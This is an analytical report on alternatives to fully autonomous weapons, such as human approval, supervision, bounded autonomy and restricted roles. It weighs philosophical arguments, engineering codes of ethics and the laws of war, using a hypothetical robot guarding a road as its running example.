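# Alternatives to autonomous robot soldiers: human control, restricted roles and compromise under engineering ethics

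## What lies between a robot soldier and no robot at all?

Military robots do battlefield work in place of a person, such as watching, carrying loads, clearing bombs or shooting. The most disputed are autonomous weapons, which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further action by a person. Some philosophers and engineers want armed forces to develop these weapons because they would keep soldiers out of danger. Others think nobody should build them. Several options fall between these positions. A person can keep part of the work, the machine can do less, or its makers can restrict what the buyer may do with it.

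Some of this middle ground is already in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes current practice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Its definition of autonomous weapons includes mines and ship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Nearly all of these weapons are watched by an operator who can intervene. The ICRC warns that these limits are loosening.

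### The steps of an attack

Armed forces call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. Accounts differ on how many steps it has, but a person or a machine has to find a possible target, identify it, track it, decide to attack it, fire, and assess the result.

A ground robot guarding the road to an army camp might carry a camera, a heat sensor and a machine gun. Enemy vehicles may use the road, but so may farmers, ambulances and the camp's own patrols. The robot finds an object when its sensors register movement half a kilometre away. Software identifies the object by comparing the readings with a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings, such as shape, heat or radio signal, that a weapon treats as a target. The robot then tracks the object, keeping the gun's sight on it as it passes behind a hedge. The decision to fire has two parts that are easily confused: choosing this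 object as the target, and judging that force against it is right at this moment. The shot is followed by an assessment of whether the vehicle has stopped, who else was in the way, and whether to shoot again.

A machine can take over any of these steps, though it does not always do the same work as the person it replaces. A computer tracking a vehicle does roughly what a gunner does, only faster. But when a computer takes over the decision to fire, a match between the readings and the profile triggers the shot, and the person who switched the weapon on cannot know beforehand what it will strike, or exactly when and where. Much of the ICRC's concern comes from this. Assessment, though it is the last step, is also important, because a robot that works out for itself that its first burst missed will fire a second without anyone having considered either.

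The philosopher Erich Riesen uses a coarser military scheme of four steps (observe, orient, decide, act) in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He points out that plenty of modern equipment already performs every step except the decision. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) likewise treats the ability to select a target without human involvement as the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon.

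### Autonomy belongs to functions

"Autonomous" therefore describes how a machine performs a particular step, and its appearance is a poor guide to this. A buried mine is an autonomous weapon even if it contains no computer, while a humanoid robot with a rifle is not if a soldier steers it remotely and pulls the trigger. The ICRC expressly excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already defined. So a drone that flies itself across a front line is not an autonomous weapon if it waits for its operator to choose a target and fire.

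Two cases from 2026 suggest that similar drones can differ in whether a person or software selects the target. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June that a new interceptor drone could carry out most of an interception by itself, but that the operator picked the incoming aircraft and gave the command to engage. On 6 July, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to an investigation by The New York Times, which Outlook India summarised in October, human operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected the specific object to hit, probably propane tanks. That finding is based on accounts from Ukrainian officials and specialists and an examination of the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

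### Seven arrangements for one road

The alternatives run from the most human involvement in the attack to the least, and then to three measures that work differently.

Under remote operation, a person at a distance steers the robot, aims it and fires. The road guard is then little more than a remote-controlled gun, which a soldier in the camp aims and fires while watching the video.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. For example, the robot spots a vehicle, labels it hostile, aims at it and waits for a soldier to press "approve". The soldier assesses a target the robot has already identified, whereas a remote operator has to identify the target from video.

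With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a robot might announce that it will fire at a vehicle in ten seconds, then do so unless a soldier presses "stop". An ICRC report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, calls this supervisory control and notes that it can apply to specific functions of a system as well as to the whole.

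Under bounded autonomy, the weapon attacks without human approval or supervision, but only within limits that a person has set on targets, place, time and number of attacks. For example, an officer might allow the robot to fire no more than twice, only at armoured vehicles on one stretch of the road between midnight and 4 a.m., with the gun locked outside those limits.

With built-in refusal, a robot's software blocks any attack that its rules forbid, even one that a person has ordered. For example, if a soldier presses the trigger but the software detects a red cross on the side of the target vehicle, the gun does not fire. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has gone further, arguing that robots could in time fight more lawfully than people do.

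A restricted role is a military task that does not include the use of force. The robot at the road has no gun. It searches the verges for buried bombs and drags wounded soldiers back to the camp.

Conditions on use restrict what a robot's owners may do with it, without changing the hardware. For example, an army could buy an armed robot under a contract that forbids the army to switch on any mode in which the gun fires without a person's approval. This safeguard depends on the army keeping its word, or on someone being able to check.

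These arrangements are easy to combine. A robot can need approval for each shot, carry software that blocks some of the shots a person approves, and come with a restrictive contract. Remote operation and a human in the loop are full alternatives to autonomous weapons. A robot with a human on the loop, or under bounded autonomy, is still an autonomous weapon, though a restricted one, because it selects and attacks targets with no further human action. The ICRC also treats such restricted robots as autonomous weapons. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and for the rest it wants effective supervision and limits on targets, area and duration.

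### Labels and settings

Writers commonly describe weapons as having a human in, on or out of the loop, where "out" covers any weapon that attacks with no person approving or supervising. The phrases describe how people and machines share the work. As Outlook India notes, they are not legal categories that states have agreed on, and writers apply them differently. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), puts a self-aiming rifle that fires only at a target a person has selected "on" the loop, though by the definitions above a person is in it. The entry also places the US Navy's Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, out of the loop because a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The ICRC describes guns of this type as human-supervised because the user can cancel or suspend an attack. Both descriptions fit, since a person has the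 means to stop the gun but may not be able to react in time.

*Warfare* sensibly concludes that "on" and "out" differ in degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. The commander can switch the gun off, but it would be odd to call an off switch alone supervision. The same doubt applies to the robot at the road. A soldier with ten seconds to stop each shot has a real veto when overseeing one robot and one vehicle. With twelve robots, the same soldier may be unable to use that veto, even though the machines are unchanged.

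People can sometimes change how autonomous a weapon is in moments. Riesen gives two examples on the Blog of the APA. The US Navy's Aegis combat system becomes a supervised autonomous weapon when its crew selects a mode called Auto-Special. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area looking for enemy radars, can complete an attack without supervision in at least one of its settings. If the robot at the road has a menu offering "fire on approval" and "fire unless stopped", a sergeant can switch between them, perhaps because the radio link has become unreliable or the night shift is short of people. A promise that a weapon "has a human in the loop" therefore describes how people run it today, unless its builders have left out the other mode.

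International talks have begun to deal with this. In September 2026, the chair of the UN expert group on the subject said, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that the group's working characterisation depends on what a system can do rather than on its purpose. That would seem to cover a switchable weapon whatever its current setting. But no treaty fixes the categories. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which these talks take place, agreed on two years of work towards an instrument but not on a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

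### The case for building

The best-known argument for military robots is the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, published in 2010. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) explains that the principle requires anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal to choose, other things being equal, means that do not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in some way that safer means cannot. The means must also be just and must not make the world worse. Strawser applied the principle to remotely piloted aircraft and concluded that, in a just war, an armed force has a duty to use them if it can do so without a significant loss of capability. By the same reasoning, if a robot can guard a road as well as a sentry, an officer who posts the sentry anyway risks a life unnecessarily.

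Strawser did not extend the principle to autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override it. Riesen thinks Strawser stopped too early, because soldiers risk depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt as well as death. Riesen therefore extends the principle to psychological risk and to moral risk, the danger of becoming blameworthy for a wrongful killing. He argues that commanders would have strong reason to use an autonomous weapon that obeyed the laws of war as reliably as the average system with a human in the loop, because it would spare soldiers both risks. The published version, *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), makes this case for both supervised and unsupervised weapons. *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) also defends such weapons, but on the ground that some of them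 would redistribute risk fairly.

Riesen argues that blame for a mistake would shift from a young soldier to commanders, manufacturers and the bodies that set standards, and he considers it an advantage that more people would share it. He compares two ways of deciding on a drone strike that will kill three civilians. In the first, one commander decides. In the second, an eleven-member panel of ethicists, civilians and officers votes. He prefers the panel even if both would reach the same decision, because he thinks heavy guilt borne by one person is worse than the same total divided among many, just as one person's agony is worse than a hundred mild pains.

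The comparison is imperfect because every member of the panel looks at that house and those civilians, whereas the designers and regulators of an autonomous weapon never see the situation in which it kills. Critics fear that spreading blame this way will leave a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful death caused by a machine. Riesen denies that such a gap exists.

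Remote operation already takes the sentry off the road. Riesen further argues that a machine can hold its fire in doubtful cases because nobody dies if it is destroyed, but he concedes that this supports remotely controlled vehicles just as well. Autonomy's remaining advantage is that it relieves the operator's conscience and mind. This matters, since drone pilots too can suffer post-traumatic stress, as Olsthoorn notes, but it is a much weaker reason than saving lives. The practical reason may be stronger. An enemy can cut off the remote operator by jamming the radio link, and the army must then send the sentry back out or let the robot act alone.

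Olsthoorn reports a worry that applies even to remotely controlled robots. Strawser's principle compares ways of fighting a battle that will happen anyway, but armed forces have also used drones where they would not have sent pilots, for example to kill selected people in Pakistan and Yemen. In those cases, the alternative to a drone attack was no attack. Riesen answers that the same objection applies to any technology that makes fighting safer, and that how much this increases the frequency of war is an empirical question.

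### The case for building nothing

The philosopher John Forge argues in Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* that weapons research first produces plans and know-how, and only then guns. His example is the designer of the AK-47 rifle. Rifles wear out, but anyone who has the design can make more, for purposes the designer never foresaw. Someone who works on a weapon to defend a decent country may be right about that country in that decade and still not know who will have the design in forty years. The engineer would need to know this to justify the work by the harm it will prevent.

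Forge argues in *The Morality of weapons research* that working only on defence does not help, because no weapon is inherently defensive. He holds that engineers are responsible for how others can use their tools and have a professional duty not to provide the means to harm. Even the road guard, which sits beside a camp and waits, could enforce a curfew or a siege if it were driven to the edge of a village. Its software is also easier to copy than a rifle, which requires a factory.

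Taken at full strength, though, the argument applies equally to autonomous guns, remotely operated guns and Kalashnikov's rifle. It may also extend beyond weapons. *Warfare* observes that the computer vision that finds a target is very similar to what a self-driving car uses to see the road, so an engineer who refuses all military work may still develop technology that the robot uses. Refusal also conflicts with Strawser's principle if it means that a person has to stand at the road and take the risk in the robot's place.

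Forge does not treat the duty as absolute, nor does Strawser treat his principle that way. An engineer who partly accepts both can therefore ask for a machine that takes the sentry out of danger and would do limited harm in the wrong hands. A robot that only clears bombs comes close to this, as does a gun with an approval button, though only while the button stays connected.

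## What do engineers' codes of ethics require of someone who designs weapons?

Professional societies state the conduct they expect of members in codes of ethics, and most of these codes put the public's safety ahead of the client's wishes. The societies therefore reject what the philosopher Deborah Johnson calls the "guns for hire" view, that engineers should make their skills available to whoever pays, presumably as long as the project is lawful. On that view, an engineer asked to design the road guard's gun could leave the moral decision to the client. The codes stop well short of rejecting weapons work, however.

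### What four codes require

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US body, last revised its code in July 2019. Its members must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". They must also act as faithful agents of their employers. If someone overrules their judgement when life or property is in danger, they must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Suppose tests show that the road guard mistakes tractors for armoured cars at dusk, and a manager decides to deliver it anyway. An NSPE member who had objected would have to report the decision, but it is harder to say whom they should tell. The code's confidentiality rule allows disclosures that the law or the code itself requires, but a professional code does not override a state's secrecy laws.

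IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, uses the same words about the public's safety and adds a duty to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. Members must be honest and realistic in their claims, and must not retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. They also commit to avoid injuring others, but this clause seems to be about how engineers treat the people around them and would be hard to apply to the design of a gun. It refers to injury through "false or malicious actions, rumors or any other verbal or physical abuses", and it stands next to rules against harassment and discrimination.

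The code the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted in June 2018 is the most relevant to a robot whose software finds the targets. An article in the association's magazine, Communications of the ACM, about the revision mentioned war and missile targeting among the things computing now affects. Of the four codes, only ACM's deals directly with harm that a designer intends. Its Principle 1.2 defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. Those responsible for a system must ensure that any intentional harm is ethically justified, and must minimise all harm, intended or not.

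The ACM code also requires members to evaluate a system's possible risks thoroughly, with "extraordinary care" where machine learning is involved, and to disclose its limitations to the appropriate parties. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members must either reassess it frequently while it is in use or not deploy it. If misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to build the system.

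In a classroom exercise in ACM's booklet on the code, a programmer called Pat is writing the guidance system for a "cave buster" bomb meant to destroy missile sites. The explosion destroys an area 1,000 metres across, so Pat sees no need for accurate targeting, and also argues that Principle 1.2 allows intended harm. Students have to find the clauses and the people that Pat has overlooked. The exercise does not rule out the bomb itself. Pat wrongly assumes that a good reason for the harm is enough, but the same principle also requires Pat to keep the harm as small as possible.

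*An analysis of Principle 1.2* (2018) objects that the ACM principle condones intentional harm too broadly, because those responsible need not seek outside justification. The objection is fair, since a company could decide in a closed meeting that its robot's killings are justified. Under the code, members should seek review by peers and stakeholders "whenever appropriate", but the company may not think it appropriate.

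British engineers have a newer text, the Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of ethical principles for the engineering profession* (2026). It requires work to be lawful, justified, evidence-based and in the public interest. As far as is reasonably practicable, engineers must also fully consider the risks of autonomous and semi-autonomous technologies and anticipate misuse. The wording on safety is weaker than in the Engineering Council (2017) version, which required engineers to "hold paramount the health and safety of others". Health and safety are now "a leading priority", so they can give way to another priority. The two bodies also describe their principles as help with trade-offs rather than as rules.

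### Two verdicts on weapons work

None of the four codes forbids designing weapons. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which applies the society's code to particular cases, considered the question in *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*. Engineer Z's firm is designing equipment that loads live shells, bombs and missiles. The equipment protects the technicians who handle the munitions and makes loading faster and more reliable in combat. Z decides to finish the project but asks not to be assigned any more munitions work.

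The board found that protecting personnel from accidents, "military or not", fits the duty to the public. It left the other aim, more effective killing, to Z's conscience, as some engineers may choose to build weapons and others may choose not to. Z's request was also ethical, though Z will probably have to resign if the firm cannot accommodate it. The board said it was not ruling on the ethics of war. This leaves a large gap in the code's guidance, which covers how Z should take part or refuse but not which of the two to choose.

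ACM's *Case Study: Automated Active Response Weaponry* ends in a harsher verdict. Q Industries, an invented company, starts with bomb-disposal robots and drones that monitor crowds. After protesters and others attack its vehicles, it adds facial recognition to detect people who may be a threat, and then automatic tear gas, pepper spray and acoustic weapons. Several governments secretly ask for lethal versions, including some that would shoot known individuals. The company agrees, and several engineers resign. Some had already warned that someone might tamper with the poorly protected vehicles and replace the tear gas with a lethal poison. When they plan to speak out, Q sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements.

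ACM concludes that the harm is not ethically justified and that Q has violated Principle 1.2. The engineers are right to speak publicly, but the lawsuit is also justified, and they must accept the consequences.

The verdict does not easily apply to the robot at the road. Part of ACM's reasoning is that the weapons would subject innocent people to pain or death without due process. Due process is a standard for police at a demonstration, but soldiers in battle do not give it to the enemy before firing. The case is better evidence of how weapons work can escalate. Q first armed its vehicles to stop people from damaging them, and governments then asked it to extend that response to lethal force.

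### Who is "the public"?

To put the public first, engineers have to know who belongs to it. Michael Davis (2021), in *Engineering and ethics*, notes that many questions in the field concern the meaning of "public", "safety" and "paramount". In most engineering, the meaning of "public" causes little trouble. For a bridge, it includes everyone who would be hurt if the bridge fell. But a weapon protects some people by harming others, so its designer has to know whether the people it harms count as part of the public.

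"The public" could mean the engineer's fellow citizens, including their soldiers, all civilians in any country, or everyone, including enemy soldiers.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the camp is abroad, and that in a year of guarding the road two human sentries would die, and the sentries would kill one farmer by mistake and six enemy soldiers. An autonomous robot would prevent the sentries' deaths, but it would kill two farmers and nine enemy soldiers because it never hesitates.

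| Who counts as the public | Deaths with sentries | Deaths with the robot | Verdict on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own citizens | 2 | 0 | Build it |
| All civilians | 1 | 2 | Do not build this version |
| Everyone | 9 | 11 | Worse than the sentries, who also fail the test |

The first reading has some support. Armies exist to protect their own societies, and the NSPE board counted the safety of military personnel as part of the duty to the public. But the texts mostly support a broader reading. NSPE's preamble refers to the quality of life "for all people". The British statement refers to the trust that society places in engineers "nationally and globally", and the Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering want engineers to avoid shifting risks to distant places. A separate clause also already requires loyalty to the client, and the duty to the public is there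 to limit that loyalty. If "the public" meant only the client's side, the duty would not protect the people most exposed to the weapon.

The third reading also has support in the texts. ACM regards "all people" as stakeholders in computing, and its code prohibits prejudicial discrimination by nationality or military status. But if the safety of enemy soldiers were paramount, no engineer could design a rifle or a robot that carries one, and NSPE's board could not have allowed work on equipment that loads bombs. ACM's rule on intended harm avoids this problem. Under that rule, enemy soldiers count, so a designer who intends to harm them must have a justification and keep the harm small, but their safety does not override everything else. Targeting a soldier because he is fighting is also not obviously prejudice, since international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought,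 distinguishes between fighters and civilians.

That leaves all civilians as the core of the public. Davis's earlier definition in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) helps explain why. He suggested that people belong to the public if a lack of information, technical knowledge or time to deliberate makes them vulnerable to the powers an engineer wields for a client. The farmers fit this description well because they do not know what the robot's sensors treat as a hostile vehicle and have no say in where the army puts the robot. Enemy soldiers are vulnerable in some of the same ways, so the definition does not clearly exclude them, but they do know that they are at war and can shoot back.

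If the engineer counts the sentries' deaths along with the civilians', as the NSPE board's reasoning suggests, the robot looks better again, with two deaths in the invented figures against three with sentries. But simply adding up the deaths is doubtful, because the sentries have weapons, training and a warning that the road is dangerous, and the farmers have none of these. If two sentries are saved but one more farmer dies, the engineer has moved a risk from people equipped to face it to people who are not.

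The choice of reading also determines how much the alternatives to autonomy matter. If only the engineer's own side counts, an approval button is useful mainly for protecting the camp's patrols. If everyone's safety is paramount, the button doesn't make the design acceptable, because the gun still kills. Whether a person steers the robot, approves its shots or merely watches makes a great difference only if the safety of all civilians comes first and killing enemy soldiers can sometimes be justified.

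### What to do when duties conflict

Even an engineer who knows who counts as the public will have conflicting duties to the farmers, the sentries and the employer. *Engineering Ethics: Concepts and Cases*, a widely used textbook by Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins, teaches two methods that help with such conflicts.

The first, which they call line-drawing, compares a disputed case with clear ones. The engineer picks a plainly acceptable case and a plainly wrong one, lists the features that matter, and asks which case the disputed one resembles more on each feature. For the road guard, a bomb-disposal robot could serve as the acceptable case and Q's lethal vehicle as the wrong one. The road guard is like Q's vehicle in that its makers intend it to harm people and it puts bystanders at risk, but its intended targets are enemy soldiers rather than demonstrators. It is closer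 to the bomb-disposal robot if its makers have tested it against local traffic and told the army where it fails, and closer to Q's vehicle if anyone with a laptop can load a new target profile.

Some features matter more than others, so counting resemblances will not settle a case, and an engineer who wants a particular result can choose features that produce it. Line-drawing is more useful for finding out what would have to change for a design to be acceptable. Better testing and a locked target profile would move the road guard towards the acceptable case, but a stronger gun or longer range would not.

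The second method is to look for a "creative middle way", one that fulfils each duty at least in part. The NSPE board took a similar approach in an earlier case, which it cites in discussing Engineer Z. Wasser, an engineer intern, refused to work on irrigation for a resort in a semi-arid region because it would waste fresh water and lower the water table. The board accepted his right to refuse, but thought he could do more good by designing a sustainable alternative that would serve both the client and the environment. NSPE suggests that the same approach might work for Z, who could perhaps save more lives by staying on the project.

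The comparison with Wasser is encouraging but a little too easy. Wasser could offer the client a design that used less water and still gave the resort its grounds. Z cannot easily separate the good effect from the bad, because making the loading equipment more reliable can both protect the technician and speed up the bombing. Z's own solution, to finish the job and then move to another team, may be the better middle way. It lets Z meet the duty to the employer now and follow conscience afterwards, although it does not help the people being bombed.

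For the road guard, a middle way might be a remotely operated gun, which keeps the sentry out of danger and a person in charge of each shot, or a robot that only watches the road and raises an alarm. Neither gives the army everything it wants, because the remote gun depends on a radio link and the alarm robot still needs soldiers to respond. This method normally gives up part of each duty, which is acceptable as long as what remains of each is worth having. An approval step can fail that test by protecting neither the sentries nor the farmers, if it is slow enough to let attackers through yet so rushed that the soldier presses the button without looking.

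A middle way also fails when one of the duties is absolute. Someone who believes that all killing is wrong would still object to a gun that kills fewer people. Similarly, the NSPE code forbids engineers to complete, sign or seal plans that do not conform to applicable engineering standards, even if the plans nearly conform. If the client insists, engineers must notify the proper authorities and withdraw. Legal prohibitions work the same way. If states adopted the ban that the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons that target people, an engineer could not comply by adding a supervisor to such a weapon.

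The word "paramount" is close to absolute when safety conflicts with another kind of duty. An engineer may not compromise between the farmers' safety and the employer's delivery date. The word is much less helpful when both duties are about safety, as when the farmers' lives have to be weighed against the sentries'. A middle way is most valuable in that conflict, because a design that lowers both risks makes the choice between them less urgent.

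### Standards for the design process

Codes state duties but give few instructions for carrying them out. Davis, in *Ethical Issues in the Global Arms Industry* (2021), writes that engineers are central to much of that industry and are constrained by technical standards as well as codes. The IEEE Standards Association has published several standards on ethics in design, including two that could help the designers of a military robot.

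IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for turning ethical concerns into requirements that engineers can build to and test. The team first studies how and where people will use the system and whom it will affect. It then finds out what those people value, ranks the values, and translates them into requirements. It designs the system to reduce the risk of violating those requirements and keeps records that others can inspect. For the gun at the road, the team would learn early on that farmers and ambulances use the route. "Protect civilians" might become a requirement that the gun stay locked whenever its sensors cannot tell a tractor from an armoured car, which testers could check.

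The process makes the farmers hard to forget, but it does not guarantee that they come first. A team could follow every step, document its decision carefully, and still rank the sentries' safety above everything else. Consulting the people affected is also harder for a weapon than for most products, because an army will rarely tell the residents of a future battlefield what it is planning and will not consult the enemy.

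IEEE 7007, also from 2021, is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them. It covers norms and ethical principles, privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations by robots. If designers, operators and investigators share definitions of a violation and the agent responsible for it, they can write rules for a robot and later examine its logs without arguing over terms, but people still have to decide which rules the robot should follow.

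A 2016 draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* recommended that technical organisations accept meaningful human control of weapons as beneficial to society. This disputed standard requires a person to have enough information, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. The draft also called for audit trails, and for professional codes that properly address work intended to cause harm. ACM's Principle 1.2 partly addresses such work, but the IEEE code still has no comparable clause.

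In 2024, a research group of the association published a framework for human decision-making throughout the lifecycle of autonomous and intelligent defence systems. It covers more than the decision to fire. Before anyone switches on the road guard, an engineer has chosen the images that train its software, someone has set how high its confidence score must be before it labels a vehicle hostile, and a manager has accepted the test results. Each of these people affects which vehicles the robot will fire at. Designers therefore have more responsibility than the "guns for hire" view allows, and a soldier's final approval cannot make up for poor earlier decisions.

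### Four questions for any design

The codes contain no checklist for weapons, but together they support four questions that an engineer can ask about any of the alternatives. The questions below are in this report's own wording, and another reader might reasonably divide the subject differently.

One test is whether the harm is justified and minimised. This follows ACM's Principle 1.2 and adds the critics' demand that the justification should convince someone outside the project. Minimising harm is the harder requirement for a robot to meet. If a remotely operated gun would guard a road just as well and kill fewer people, the autonomous version fails the test, however just the war is.

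Designers should test a weapon's limits and disclose them, because the ACM code requires them to evaluate risks and the IEEE code requires honest claims and prompt disclosure. If a design relies on a person, the tests have to include that person. For example, a laboratory test of the road guard's camera reveals little about how a tired soldier will perform after a night of approving its shots.

Foreign civilians count as fully as the engineer's neighbours. The safety of soldiers from the engineer's own country also matters, but it does not cancel the duty to civilians. Harm to enemy soldiers needs a justification, which falls under the first question.

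Whether an engineer can object and be heard depends more on the organisation than on the machine, so the answer can differ for two identical robots. NSPE members must give notice when someone overrules them and lives are in danger, and British engineers are expected to foster a culture in which people can raise concerns without fear of reprisal. Engineers and whole companies have sometimes gone further and refused military work. An engineer who finds the fault with tractors at dusk needs to reach someone with the authority to delay delivery, and in a secret project that person may be the manager who overruled the engineer.

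## What do the laws of war and humanitarian principles require?

Engineers' codes deal mainly with how people design weapons, while international humanitarian law (IHL) governs how soldiers use them. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined this treaty, but most international lawyers think its core rules bind every state as customary law. The rules do not mention autonomous weapons but still apply to them. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that armed forces must not use any weapon, autonomous or not, that they cannot use in compliance with IHL.

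### What a person has to judge

The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects, and protects enemy soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Someone therefore has to judge what a target is at the time of the attack. This is easiest with military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships, which stay military wherever they go. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to ordinary service. An armoured car on the camp's road will still be a military objective in an hour, but a farmer's lorry that has just unloaded ammunition may not be.

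People can gain or lose protection from attack faster than objects can. A civilian loses it while taking a direct part in the fighting and regains it afterwards, and a soldier gains it by dropping his rifle and raising his hands. The ICRC doubts that any general target profile could cover all the ways people move and behave in war.

On the ICRC's reading, each attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so the user must assess all possible strikes in advance, whatever might trigger them. An officer who activates an autonomous gun at midnight would have to judge every shot it might fire before 4 a.m., whereas a soldier with a rifle judges each shot seconds before firing. Lawyers disagree about this reading, because an attack could also be said to begin when the weapon selects an object. The ICRC's reading seems better, since activation may be the last point at which anyone can judge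 the strikes.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so a person has to weigh them. Destroying an armoured car might justify some risk to a nearby farmhouse if the car is leading an assault, but almost none if the enemy is already withdrawing. Software could perhaps estimate how many people are in the farmhouse. Estimating the military advantage of destroying the car would be much harder, because it depends on a battle that the robot's sensors mostly do not show.

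The rules on precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, which they can do only if someone finds out in time.

The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) examines what verification means when a machine selects the target. He describes selection as narrowing a pool of candidates in stages, using operational, legal and other criteria, and concludes that even an autonomous weapon does not fully automate it. The officer who permits the road guard to attack only armoured vehicles has done part of the selecting. But the officer has verified a category of target, not each object the robot attacks, so the robot could still kill the farmer by mistaking a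 tractor for an armoured car.

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state developing or acquiring a new weapon must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This review must establish whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects in all its normal or expected uses. The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind. It is most concerned about machine-learning systems that change after activation and about complex swarms, whose behaviour people can describe only in probabilities.

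Reviewers also have to decide when changes to a weapon make it a new one. If a team retrains the road guard's software on new images, the robot may no longer be the weapon that the lawyers approved. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain wanted states to review modifications that have a "material impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets. Ukraine's delegate added that some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews, while some that joined it have no review procedure.

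### Who answers for a wrongful death?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about the responsibility gap in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. He argues that people can fight a war justly only if they can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and they could not have predicted everything the machine would do after learning from experience. The commander did not order the attack, and the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

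The best reply is that Sparrow should look for the responsible person when the weapon is released, rather than when it selects a target. The officer chose to release a weapon that might attack the surrendering column, even though the officer did not choose that target. People already blame one another for taking risks with things they cannot fully control, such as a fierce dog or a minefield. The ICRC takes a similar legal position, that people always make the decision to launch the weapon and remain accountable for its lawfulness.

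This reply works well if the officer could have foreseen the mistake. An officer who knows that the road guard confuses tractors with armoured cars at dusk, and still switches it on then, is to blame. If nobody could have discovered the fault, perhaps nobody is to blame, but that is also true of a shell with a hidden defect.

The difficult cases lie between these two, where everyone knew that the software would sometimes behave strangely but nobody knew how. Criminal law is of limited help here because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or on some views recklessness, and an officer who relied on a favourable test report may have had none of these. Human Rights Watch (2016), which investigates abuses, gave this gap as one reason for its campaign to ban autonomous weapons. An army can narrow the gap by rejecting unpredictable weapons and naming an officer who answers for each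 activation. Sparrow's argument is therefore much stronger against opaque weapons than against autonomous weapons in general.

### Killing by target profile

The argument from dignity would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. An autonomous gun selects human targets by matching them to a profile, perhaps body heat, an upright shape and a long object in the hands. It fires when someone matches, although nobody has considered that individual and nobody is there to hear an appeal for mercy. On this view, the gun's users violate the victim's dignity by treating a person as a set of sensor readings.

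The argument has some legal basis in the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. The clause keeps civilians and soldiers under the protection of the principles of humanity and the public conscience in cases that no treaty covers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, repeats the clause. Lawyers dispute whether the clause alone can prohibit a weapon.

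Critics reply that war has never given its victims much individual attention. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates without seeing who is there, and a soldier who does see his victim may hate him. If the robot would kill fewer farmers than the sentries would, it seems odd to forbid it for the sake of the farmers' dignity. The dignity argument therefore cannot rest on an idealized view of how people kill, but this reply does not quite refute it. The artillery officer has at least judged that there are enemy soldiers at that place now, whereas nobody has made any judgment about the person who walks into the robot's view at 3 a.m.

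The dignity argument does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, but vehicles with people in them are a harder case. The target profile of an armoured car has no human features, yet the crew still die without anyone having considered them. Someone who regards dignity as decisive should probably object to autonomous attacks on these vehicles too.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and its case in an August 2026 working paper is mostly practical. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking international humanitarian law. The risk remains even where there are no civilians, such as on a fenced border strip, because a person approaching the weapon may be a soldier coming to surrender.

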